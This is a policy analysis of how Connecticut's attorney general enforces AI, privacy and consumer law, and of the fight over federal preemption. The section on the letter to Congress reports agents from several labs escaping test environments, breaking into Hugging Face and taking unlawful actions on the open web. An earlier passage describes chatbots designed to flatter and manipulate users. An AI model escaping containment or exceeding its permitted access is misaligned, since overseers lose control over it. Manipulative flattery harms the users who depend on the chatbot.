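Data security law covers chatbots, which can reveal personal data in an ordinary answer even if no one breaks into the system. Tong warned companies to prevent both "data leaks and errant outputs", according to Charfoos and Reed. If a dating site's chatbot gave one member's login details to another, the site might have to notify the first member under the state's breach law, which also covers health, financial and biometric data. The attorney general enforces this requirement, and failure to notify is an unfair trade practice.

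Tong's examples under CUTPA include false claims about a product's quality or certification, invented reviews, and AI business schemes that promise buyers an income, all of which would be deceptive with or without AI. Texas has already used its equivalent law this way. Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) describes a 2024 settlement there over misleading claims about the accuracy of a generative AI product for health care.

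Antitrust cases are harder because competitors can coordinate through software without speaking to each other. Landlords might give their confidential rents to the same program, which then recommends a price to each landlord. Tong's memorandum refers to litigation over such software, according to Captain Compliance. Connecticut had joined the U.S. Justice Department's 2024 suit against RealPage, which sells it. The state still has to show that the landlords agreed to something or shared information unlawfully. Similar rents alone would not prove that, since landlords on the same street often charge similar rents without coordinating.

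### Deleting a person from a trained model

Connecticut residents can ask a company to delete their personal data. Charfoos and Reed report that Tong expects companies to honor such requests even after the data has gone into an AI system. This is his most difficult claim, and Privacy World notes that it creates "unique data deletion challenges". Neither account mentions a method that Tong would accept.

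Suppose a woman in New Haven asks a chatbot company to delete everything it has about her. The company can erase her account and chat logs, and it can search its stored training data for her messages and remove them. But it can't delete her data from the trained model in the same way, because the model has no separate record of her. During training, a program slightly adjusts billions of numbers in response to each piece of text, so her messages may have influenced many of those numbers.

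The company has several options, and only the most expensive removes her influence with certainty.

| Method | Effect on the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model without her messages | Removes their influence completely | Can cost millions of dollars for a large model |
| Train separate parts on separate slices of data, then retrain only the part that used hers | Removes their influence completely if the parts were truly separate | The company must plan for this before training, and the model may be worse |
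| Adjust the existing model so that it stops producing her information | Removes some of the influence | The company can't easily prove it worked, and the information may resurface |
| Block answers that contain her information | None | The model still contains whatever it learned |

Retraining a large model for each request would be impractical. As a compromise, the company could block her information immediately, remove her messages from its stored data and leave them out of the next model's training data. Her messages would still influence the old model until the company retired it, so the deletion would be incomplete.

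The CTDPA defines personal data as information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person. If the model gives her phone number to anyone who asks, the company can hardly deny that it has her personal data, and Tong would probably win. If her messages only made the model slightly better at discussing gardening, the company would argue that nothing in the model relates to her, and Tong would probably lose. The CTDPA also excludes publicly available information, so many web pages fall outside the deletion right, although the legislature narrowed that exclusion in 2026.

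Tong said his office had received 70 complaints in a year, many of them about the right to delete, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, Maroney Discuss New Data Privacy Report*. But most people who complain about deletion probably want a company to close an account or remove a listing, which is much simpler than changing a model.

Tong may have a better case if the company should never have trained on the data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. Connecticut courts take guidance from federal practice when they apply CUTPA, so Tong could ask for a similar order. Because the company would have to delete the whole model, nobody would need to find one person's influence inside it. A judge might think such an order too harsh if only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

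### Investigations and letters

Tong's best-known technology cases began before the memorandum and mostly concern older products. Inside Investigator reported that he has joined other states in suing Meta and Google. In the memorandum, he presented cases over addictive design and over monopolies in search, smartphones and ticketing as examples of businesses "misusing algorithms". These cases count as AI enforcement only under a broad definition. They show that his office will take on large technology companies, but not how a court would treat a chatbot's answers.

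On 5 February 2026, Tong disclosed several active inquiries into the safety of children and teenagers online. They include work on how AI chatbots could harm minors, according to Inside Investigator. This work may not lead to a case, but it means the office was looking at chatbots almost a year before the companion rules were due to start.

Tong has also used joint letters, which cost less than lawsuits but cannot force a company to do anything. On 26 August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to technology companies, including search engines and payment platforms, about deepfake sexual images, which are realistic fakes of people who have not consented. Mondaq's *Bipartisan Effort by State AGs Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action* calls this a shift in approach, because these companies may not make the AI product that causes the harm. They could still make a deepfake site harder to find or stop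 it from taking payments. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025) later listed demands to search engines and payment platforms among the office's earlier AI work. In December 2025, Tong joined the letter that asked 13 chatbot companies for safety testing and clear warnings.

A letter can be useful in a later case, because a company that received a detailed warning from dozens of attorneys general would struggle to claim ignorance.

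Tong's first example of AI harm in the memorandum was sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. But the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced no investigation of or lawsuit against xAI.

Tong would have to use civil law if he acted. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2025 makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated pornographic images without the consent of the people they depict, Inside Investigator reported. But state's attorneys prosecute such crimes, and Tong's memorandum does not address criminal statutes, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026). He could argue that selling a tool that readily makes these images is unfair under CUTPA. The CART Act would add little, because its provenance rule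 requires data about a file's origin but does not ban any kind of image.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The Character.AI objection is a much fuller test of the older laws. Connecticut, 40 other states and the District of Columbia joined it, for a total of 42 attorneys general (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Earlier in November, Tong and the coalition had objected to Disney's plan to buy a license to some of Character.AI's technology.

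Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The states argued that selling users' chats would break that promise. They also cited a federal law that protects the data of children under 13, and state privacy laws that let people refuse a sale. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists, and each is linked to the user's profile and location data, as Greenwich Free Press reported.

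In a statement about the bankruptcy, Character.AI assured users that its privacy policy still covered their data and that they could delete their accounts, according to Giella. This does not fully address the states' main concern, which was what would happen after the sale. They said the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow the policy or honor deletion requests, and would let the buyer pass the data on again. Rijo (2026) had reported on 6 November, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the company's 48-page draft contract contained none of the nine conditions that a coalition of attorneys general had set.

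Bankruptcy law lets states use these rules to block some sales of personal data without first winning a separate lawsuit. When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who assesses the effect on consumers. The judge can approve the sale only after considering the facts and finding that nobody has shown it would violate other laws. For example, states could block a sale by showing that it would break Connecticut's privacy law.

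By early December, the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging. The states had also complained that the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was an anonymous company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Giella. After that disclosure, the ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog withdrew their objections, and the judge approved the company as lead bidder. Knowing who owns the buyer makes it easier to sue but doesn't by itself protect the chats.

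The states asked the court to reject the sale, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and add conditions to protect users. According to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, a hearing on 7 and 8 December would decide whether the deals go ahead. Disney's $20 million license is a separate transaction.

Excluding the chats might not be enough, because the buyer is also due to get the company's AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company may have built its models and other main assets from data it had no right to use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the models were built. If the models were trained on children's conversations, removing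 only the chat files would not remove what the models learned from them. But during a long delay, the platform could lose users and value, leaving less money for creditors, who may include people with claims against the company.

### What older laws can and cannot do

The older laws let Tong act on conduct before the CART Act's start dates. If a companion chatbot manipulated a child in November 2026, he could not use section 6, but he could argue under CUTPA that the company misled parents about safety or that the design was unfair. The CTDPA may also help. It requires companies that offer online services to minors to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and since July it has limited their profiling of minors for decisions about matters such as education, housing and health care, according to Captain Compliance.

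But Tong would have more to prove under CUTPA than under the new act. From January 2027, he can sue an AI companion's operator simply for having no suicide protocol. Before then, he would have to persuade a judge that the missing protocol was unfair under the cigarette rule, CUTPA's test of public policy, ethics and injury. The operator could answer that no law required a protocol and that the legislature had deliberately given operators until January to prepare one.

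Older laws also do not give job applicants the notice that the CART Act will require from October 2027. An employer that uses a résumé screener in 2026 without telling applicants is probably not deceiving anyone under CUTPA, because silence is deceptive only if the employer has a duty to speak. The CTDPA does not require this notice either, because it does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants.

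Other harms fall outside business law. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home is not engaged in trade, so Tong could not use CUTPA against the teenager, though he could pursue the company that supplied the tool. A consumer protection case about a dangerous frontier model would also be difficult before the model had hurt anyone or its developer had misled customers. In the memorandum, Tong called his existing powers "the most effective tools available", but these gaps explain why he also supported more protections through legislation.

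### How much warning companies get

Broad laws make it harder for businesses to tell whether they are complying. Predicting whether a judge will find a chatbot's sad farewell "unscrupulous" is harder than checking whether a subscription notice was given. A large AI lab can pay lawyers to estimate the risk, while a small firm may learn what the law means only when the state sues it. Tong's memorandum helps a little, but it doesn't bind courts, and following it doesn't guarantee that his office will leave a company alone.

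Chris Davis, vice president of CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, used the memorandum to argue that existing laws already gave consumers and businesses "meaningful protections" and that overlapping new AI rules would burden small employers without legal staff. His worry about cost is reasonable, but although relying only on older laws would mean fewer forms for small employers, it would also leave them less certain about what they may do.

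The law firm Buchalter replies, in effect, that companies can predict most of these cases because the state would accuse them of discrimination, deception, misuse of data or price fixing, which their lawyers already know how to assess. This argument is convincing for a fake review or a biased loan model, but less convincing for deleting data from a trained model, where even a careful company cannot tell how much Tong would require.

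AI-specific laws don't always give companies clearer notice of what is illegal than older laws do. The CART Act specifies how often a chatbot must remind a child that it is an AI, but its test of "industry standards" for protecting children is hardly more precise than CUTPA's term "unfair". Under CUTPA, a court could order a company that made an honest mistake to stop and repay customers, but could not fine it for a wilful violation, which limits the company's financial risk.

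## The office's privacy enforcement record and its resources for AI

The office's enforcement of the CTDPA, the state privacy law that took effect in July 2023, is the closest evidence of how Tong will use the CART Act. In the privacy law's first two and a half years, the office enforced it mostly by sending letters and reached one settlement, for $85,000. The nine people who do this work will probably handle much of the AI enforcement too, and the legislature has given them little extra help.

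### Complaints, letters and sweeps

The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General received almost 70 complaints in a year, according to its *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 22 involved potentially exempt businesses or data, often because a "people search" website had built a profile from public records. Some companies did not maintain a working email address for privacy questions.

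Seventy complaints is a small number for a state of more than 3.5 million people, but a single complaint can start a wide inquiry. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), which covers 2024, describes a resident who received an advertisement for cremation services soon after finishing chemotherapy. The office questioned the cremation company, the analytics firm that had chosen the recipients and the data broker that had supplied the data. It found that they had used only names, ages and zip codes. Even so, the cremation company rewrote its privacy notice, and the analytics firm agreed not to use sensitive data about Connecticut residents in future campaigns.

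The office also looks for violations itself through "sweeps", in which it reviews many companies' privacy notices and writes to those with obvious defects. The first three sweeps produced more than two dozen cure notices, which gave companies 60 days to correct a violation, and nearly all the companies took steps to comply. By the end of 2025 the office had carried out five sweeps of privacy notices and several more of cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. One company's banner had a brightly colored "AGREE" button but made visitors open a separate window to refuse.

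Sweeps would suit the AI duties that staff can check from outside a company. From January 2027, for example, the office could visit the websites of 50 AI companion operators and write to any that had not published a self-harm protocol.

### After the mandatory cure period

Until the end of 2024, the CTDPA required the office to give companies a chance to fix any correctable violation. Since then, the office has been able to decide case by case whether to offer that chance. In August 2025, it joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that seemed to ignore the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell the user's data. The states asked for immediate compliance instead of offering 60 days to fix the problem.

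The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General has warned that it will use "the full weight of our enforcement authority" as more time passes since the cure period. So far there is little evidence that it has become stricter. It still sends violation notices, and its account of 2025 includes no lawsuit under the CTDPA. The one settlement penalized a company for missing a deadline under the old system.

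In November 2023 the office told TicketNetwork, which sells event tickets online, that its privacy notice was hard to read, omitted key rights and contained tools that did not work. TicketNetwork should have fixed these problems by January 2024 but took until December. It paid $85,000 and agreed to review the notice at least once a year, keep records of Connecticut residents' data requests and report on them to the office.

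### What companies paid

The office has settled more cases under the state's older laws on data breaches and data security. The table compares TicketNetwork's payment with the payments in the five breach settlements the office described for 2025.

| Company | Main problem | Connecticut residents affected | Paid to Connecticut | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TicketNetwork | Defective privacy notice, corrected about 11 months late | Not stated | $85,000 | – |
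| Omni Healthcare | Reported a ransomware attack after more than 14 months | 330 | $105,000 | $318 |
| Fresenius Medical Care | Exposed Social Security numbers and health information | 9,483 | $116,085 | $12 |
| Illuminate Education | Lacked basic security for students' data | 26,680 or 28,610 (the office gives both) | $150,000 | $5–6 |
| WebTPA | Exposed sensitive personal information | 49,855 | $200,000 | $4 |
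| PharMerica and its parent | Weak security and late, inadequate notice | 105,057 | $200,000 | $2 |

The six payments total about $856,000 and were not proportional to the number of people affected. Omni paid far more per person than the others, apparently because it waited so long to report the attack, which companies have 60 days to do.

PharMerica paid $200,000, but it would have faced a maximum of about $525 million if a court had counted each affected resident as a separate wilful violation at $5,000. An AI company that settles early would probably pay a similarly tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum under the CART Act, though it may have to accept years of reporting to the office.

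Larger settlements tend to come from multistate coalitions. In 2024, Connecticut helped lead a coalition of 50 attorneys general that reached a $52 million settlement with Marriott over a breach of its guest database. The office could use the same approach against a large AI lab, since a harmful chatbot would usually affect more than one state.

### Clues to how the office will read the AI rules

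The privacy reports also show how the office interprets vague legal terms, some of which reappear in the CART Act. For example, a companion's notice that it is an AI must be "clear and conspicuous", the same phrase the CTDPA uses for links that let people refuse the sale of their data. The office interprets the phrase using Federal Trade Commission guidance, under which a disclosure must be "difficult to miss". It doubts that a link at the bottom of a long web page qualifies. A companion operator that prints "AI-generated" in pale gray under the chat box should therefore expect a letter from the office, even if the words stay on screen throughout the conversation.

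The CTDPA's protections for minors apply if a company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor or willfully disregards the fact. In 2025 the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General called this test a weakness and asked for one based on what a company "knew or should have known". The CART Act's test for companions is whether the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. This is much closer to what the office requested, so Tong's lawyers are likely to read the test broadly.

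Staff also test products instead of relying on what companies tell them. They tried a fertility tracker on iPhones and Android phones to see where its data went. In a popular game, they found software that companies commonly use for targeted advertising. They could similarly test a companion chatbot by posing as a 15-year-old and trying to end the conversation.

The office has moved more slowly when a product's design may harm children. It sent only two violation notices in the first year of the minors' privacy rules. In its investigations, it also asks for the risk assessments that the CTDPA requires companies to write. The companion rules don't require these assessments, but an operator covered by the CTDPA may already have one that the office can demand.

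### The unnamed chatbot company

In its February 2026 report, the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General said it was investigating a technology company with a chatbot platform over alleged harm to minors from "certain design features". It did not name the company or the features. It said chatbots in general tend to manipulate and flatter users and reinforce their delusions, because companies design them to keep people using them.

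The investigation may have started much earlier. In April 2025 the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General mentioned an inquiry letter to a technology company that journalists had linked to harm to minors and addictive design. If this was the same company, the inquiry had lasted at least ten months by February. The description would fit Character.AI, whose sale Tong opposed in November, but also some of its rivals.

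The office often withholds the names of companies it is investigating. It referred to 23andMe only as "a genetic testing and ancestry company" until the company went bankrupt and the office intervened to protect customers' genetic data. But it named the messaging app Kik as soon as it opened its investigation in September 2026.

The office's annual reports have so far been a better guide to new legislation than to lawsuits. Swift (2026), in *Connecticut AG calls out data brokers, chatbots, carmakers as privacy risks*, reported that Tong had given "pointed warnings" to all three industries about possible enforcement in the coming months, but the legislature acted first on chatbots. The office had written that existing laws applied to chatbots but that a specific law was necessary, and the CART Act passed less than three months later. That year, legislators also narrowed the exemption for public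 records and passed a genetic privacy law, both of which the office had requested.

### Nine people and a technology fellow

When Tong released the February report, he listed the nine members of the Privacy Section, which wrote it: a chief, five other lawyers, an investigator, a paralegal and an administrative assistant. They enforce the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), the breach and data security laws and two federal privacy laws, and they advise Tong on bills. In 2025 they received more than 1,830 breach notifications, or about seven per working day, and sent 63 warning letters about late notifications.

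The AI sections that Tong enforces create no posts for investigators or lawyers. An earlier version of the bill had a broader plan for oversight that included an "Artificial Intelligence Policy Office" under its own director, according to a summary from the Connecticut General Assembly, but the final act omitted the office.

Section 35 requires Tong to work with a nonprofit organization to set up a technology fellowship and appoint one fellow, but only "within available appropriations", which means any money has to come from his existing budget. The fellow will help the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, and advise it on proposed laws and on materials for education and enforcement.

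Even one good engineer could help considerably. The office's lawyers can check whether a subscription notice exists, but they may need an expert to judge whether a company could have made provenance data harder to remove, or whether it tested an AI companion adequately. The legislature set no deadline for the appointment, however, and the fellowship program ends on 30 June 2029, 18 months after the social media rules begin, so a complex case could easily outlast it.

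Section 18 gives Tong, or someone he chooses, a nonvoting seat on a working group that must recommend further AI policy by 1 February 2027. The legislature reserved six of the 16 voting seats for the AI industry or industries that use or relate to AI, and two more for small businesses. Tong can still try to persuade the group, whose subjects include resources for state oversight of AI, laws on general-purpose models and a special court for technology disputes. Such a court could help him if judges with technical experience handled chatbot cases faster, but the group can only recommend it.

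### New York's dedicated unit

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, chose a more visible arrangement, announcing the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, would lead it. The unit will take charge of enforcing the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models, from 1 January 2027. It will also help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, and develop policy proposals.

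In *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) placed the unit within the Economic Justice Division and wrote that it would work closely with the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology and lend expertise to the rest of the office. James did not give the unit's size or budget there. It could be smaller than Connecticut's Privacy Section, so the announcement doesn't prove that New York will enforce its laws more vigorously.

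New York's unit has two clear advantages. Companies and whistleblowers know whom to contact, and the RAISE Act, unlike the CART Act, requires developers to report serious safety concerns promptly. Connecticut's office may benefit from New York's work, since the two states have cooperated before. They reached the Illuminate settlement jointly with California, and New York and California together received $4.95 million of the $5.1 million.

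### Why a safety certificate will not help against Tong

From July 2027 to June 2030, AI companies can have their models certified through a Department of Consumer Protection pilot program, in which approved independent organizations will check the models against standards for preventing harm. Under section 33, a company can use the certificate in some private lawsuits, but not in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

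Suppose an approved organization certifies in 2028 that a companion chatbot handles talk of self-harm safely, and a teenager then injures himself after using it. If his family sues for personal injury, the company can show the certificate to the court, provided it covers that risk. But if Tong sues over the same chatbot, the court cannot consider the certificate or presume from it that the company was careful.

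The ban matters because Tong's case would depend on whether the company's precautions met "industry standards", and the company would naturally offer a certificate as evidence that they did. It could still call its engineers and present its own test results, but it would have to defend the precautions without relying on someone else's approval of them.

A good reason for the ban is that the state should not have to accept a lenient assessor's verdict, and lenient assessors may attract more customers if companies pay for their own assessments. But the ban will also keep some relevant evidence from judges and give careful companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

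The Connecticut General Assembly also drafted one exception badly. The exception says the evidence rules "shall not apply" to a company that acted recklessly, misled its auditor or failed to make required corrections. Legislators presumably meant to stop such a company from using its certificate in private lawsuits. Read literally, however, the exception also lifts the ban on using certificates as evidence in Tong's cases, so a reckless company could show the court its certificate but a careful one could not. A judge would be unlikely to accept that result.

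Tong may benefit from the program. The auditing organizations must share data with the department and report to it every year, and the department already works with his office on consumer cases. If an auditor suspended a company's certificate, Tong could argue that the ban covers only evidence of "verification or good standing" and therefore not the suspension.

### Where the comparison with privacy fails

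The privacy record suggests that Tong's office will usually write to companies before suing them, and will settle with those that cooperate. The record is more useful for predicting how the office will handle missing notices than how it will respond when a child is harmed. Nobody is likely to demand a lawsuit over a badly formatted privacy notice, but if a companion chatbot encouraged a Connecticut teenager to commit suicide, Tong would face strong pressure to sue quickly and seek far more than $85,000.

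Companies in the early privacy cases could also count on 60 days to comply, which AI companies cannot.

Complaints may also be less useful for enforcing the AI law than for enforcing privacy law. People who ask a company to delete their data know when it ignores them, but a job applicant who receives no notice about résumé software may not know the software exists. A child who has grown attached to a chatbot may not want to report it. The office will need to find more of these violations itself, through sweeps, product tests and whistleblowers.

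Settlements also leave the office's interpretation of the law untested in court. TicketNetwork had little reason to spend heavily on a court fight over $85,000. A large AI company might well fight an order to keep minors off its main product, and argue over "industry standards", the users' ages and free speech. Such a case could occupy several of the section's six lawyers for years, while the section continued to receive seven breach notifications a day.

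## The letter to Congress and the dispute over federal authority

Even with more staff, Tong could not use the CART Act to make an AI company test a powerful model or delay its release. In a letter dated 23 September 2026, a week after his advisory, he and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the most advanced systems. They also asked it to leave state AI laws alone, which may be harder to get because President Trump and several members of Congress want to override at least some of those laws.

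### What the attorneys general asked for

New York's Letitia James led the coalition of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa that wrote to the four party leaders in Congress. The coalition was barely bipartisan, as Connecticut Daily Intel identifies only one Republican signatory, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. But 15 Republican attorneys general had already written to OpenAI in August, demanding that it preserve records and halt some risky cybersecurity tests, so the concern extended beyond those who signed the September letter.

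The coalition mainly cited incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open web and taken dangerous and unlawful actions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). The coalition accused OpenAI of playing down its incident. It argued that the companies might be able to prevent such harm but had too little incentive to do so quickly.

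The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal. Their evidence for this explanation was weaker than their evidence for the incidents, which the companies admitted. Companies also use reinforcement learning to teach models to follow rules, so the problem may be what they reward.

The coalition wanted any federal law to include:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks;
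- government-led investigations of AI incidents, with public findings;
- experienced safety leaders who can make critical decisions without pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation on the pace of development and on preventing harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

Connecticut has almost nothing like the first four. The coalition cited existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, and from 1 January New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The CART Act would not require a lab to tell Tong if an agent escaped from it.

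Tong's office called the letter an "S.O.S." in the title of its 24 September announcement. Tong attacked Trump's "callous inaction" and repeated his complaint about Washington. He also asked Congress to protect "our jobs", which was not one of the coalition's five demands.

### Tong's position on preemption

Preemption means that a valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can override just the state rules that conflict with federal law, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all.

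Tong has consistently opposed preemption. In May 2025 he was one of 40 attorneys general who signed a letter, announced by the Washington State Attorney General, objecting to a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That November he joined 36 others in opposing another attempt at preemption, which he called "a handout to Big Tech", Inside Investigator reported. The signatories listed by the Connecticut Attorney General include Idaho, Louisiana and Tennessee, which did not sign the September 2026 letter. Republican officials may find it easier to defend their own powers than to ask for new federal regulation. In December 2025, the week Trump signed an order against state AI laws, Tong promised to defend the states' power to regulate, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *CT's Tong joins 41 AGs seeking AI safeguards*.

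Tong's request for federal rules is consistent with this, because he wants them to set a minimum. If Congress required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, the company could do so and still obey a Connecticut requirement that its chatbot offer parents screen-time tools.

In his public comments on these letters, Tong did not offer to give up any state rules in return for strong federal ones. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has been more flexible. He wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that preemption would be appropriate if the federal law were "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. Colorado still signed the September letter, which demanded no preemption, so some signatories may see that demand as an opening position.

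### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and required it to make states with laws on the list ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants, such as a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money.

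The order cannot repeal a state law. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the order did not by itself change companies' duties under state AI laws. As of early December 2026, the order alone still did not limit Tong's power to enforce the CART Act. Stopping him would require a Justice Department win in court, a valid agency rule, or an act of Congress.

The Justice Department could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) wrote that such challenges "appear unlikely to be successful". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the executive order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" (MacKenzie, *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*). Gibson Dunn's view carries more weight because Carson's group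 opposes preemption, while the firm was advising companies that might have welcomed a federal victory.

The federal government could use funding to pressure Connecticut even without a court ruling against the act. The broadband program is worth $42.45 billion nationally, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, though the order puts at risk only funds that are not for building networks. The Commerce Department's list was due in March, more than two months before the CART Act became law, so the department would probably have to update it to include the act. If a federal agency demanded a promise not to enforce the act, Tong would very likely sue. In September 2026 alone, he announced court victories over federal penalties linked to food aid and over cuts to social programs.

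Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The law firm Covington connects this step to laws like California's frontier AI act, which requires developers to publish safety information. Connecticut's frontier rules don't require this, so the standard would have less to override there. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers. That argument applies poorly to the CART Act, because requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI makes it more truthful.

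### The White House accord

On 29 September, six days after the date of the letter, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

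The accord is voluntary and does not override any state law, so in early December 2026 it left Tong's powers as they were.

These promises resemble some of what the attorneys general wanted, but the companies hire the auditors themselves. The coalition had asked for federal oversight and public findings.

The accord could even help Tong a little. If a company falsely told Connecticut customers that it had passed an independent safety audit, he could sue it for deception under CUTPA, but not merely for failing to hire an auditor.

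### Proposals in Congress

Congress could limit Tong's power more directly but has struggled to agree on how. The Senate rejected a pause on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and Republicans failed to add preemption to a defense bill that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal.

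In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

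Preemption might strengthen Tong's enforcement powers. Trahan's office said state attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. If Tong could seek those penalties, one day's violation could cost a developer as much as 1,000 violations of Connecticut's frontier rules.

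In July the two representatives introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, after seven weeks of talks with interested groups. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that no text had appeared, so no one could tell how many state laws it would affect. The bill would give Tong the strong federal oversight he wants along with the preemption he opposes.

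Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Lau and colleagues reported that in September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### One national standard or many state laws

Trump's main argument is that 50 sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for startups. He also said companies could not get even a reasonable change approved if they had to go to every state. This exaggerates the burden in Connecticut, where the CART Act does not require anyone to get approval for a model. But a small company with a companion app does have to keep track of notice and safety rules that differ by state.

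The administration has a better argument about how companies build models. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "inherently interstate" and important to foreign policy and national security. A lab usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it makes little sense for each state to run its own version of the same safety test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the AI race "pass/fail versus China".

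OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have also called for national standards, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They would save money under a single set of rules, and more if the rules were weak. Trahan, by contrast, wants a national standard in order to strengthen oversight. She said in her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* that developers should have "a single, clear national standard to build on".

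Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not justified replacing them. James argues that every state should be able to protect its own residents. Carson warned that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft falls well short of that, since he said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

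In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison compared AI to aircraft and aspirin, which the government regulates to protect public health. The comparison is a better argument for federal testing than for state rules, because federal agencies do most of the safety regulation in both industries. States have a stronger claim to regulate how a chatbot treats a child in New Haven or how an employer treats applicants in Hartford, because local officials are more likely to hear those complaints and Congress has not provided a substitute for state rules.

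### Which parts of the CART Act are exposed

The table compares the June draft with the White House framework of March 2026. The framework is only a recommendation to Congress, but it shows which state laws the administration would keep. The table's entries are inferences from general wording, since neither proposal names the CART Act.

| Part of the act | Under the June draft | Under the White House framework |
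|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers (section 2) | Probably overridden | Probably overridden |
| Provenance data (section 15) | Probably overridden | At risk |
| AI companions (sections 4–6) | Probably kept | Unclear, but safer for minors than for adults |
| Employment notices (sections 7–12) | Mostly kept | Some risk |
| Subscription terms (section 1) | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Discrimination law (sections 13–14) | Probably kept | Probably kept |

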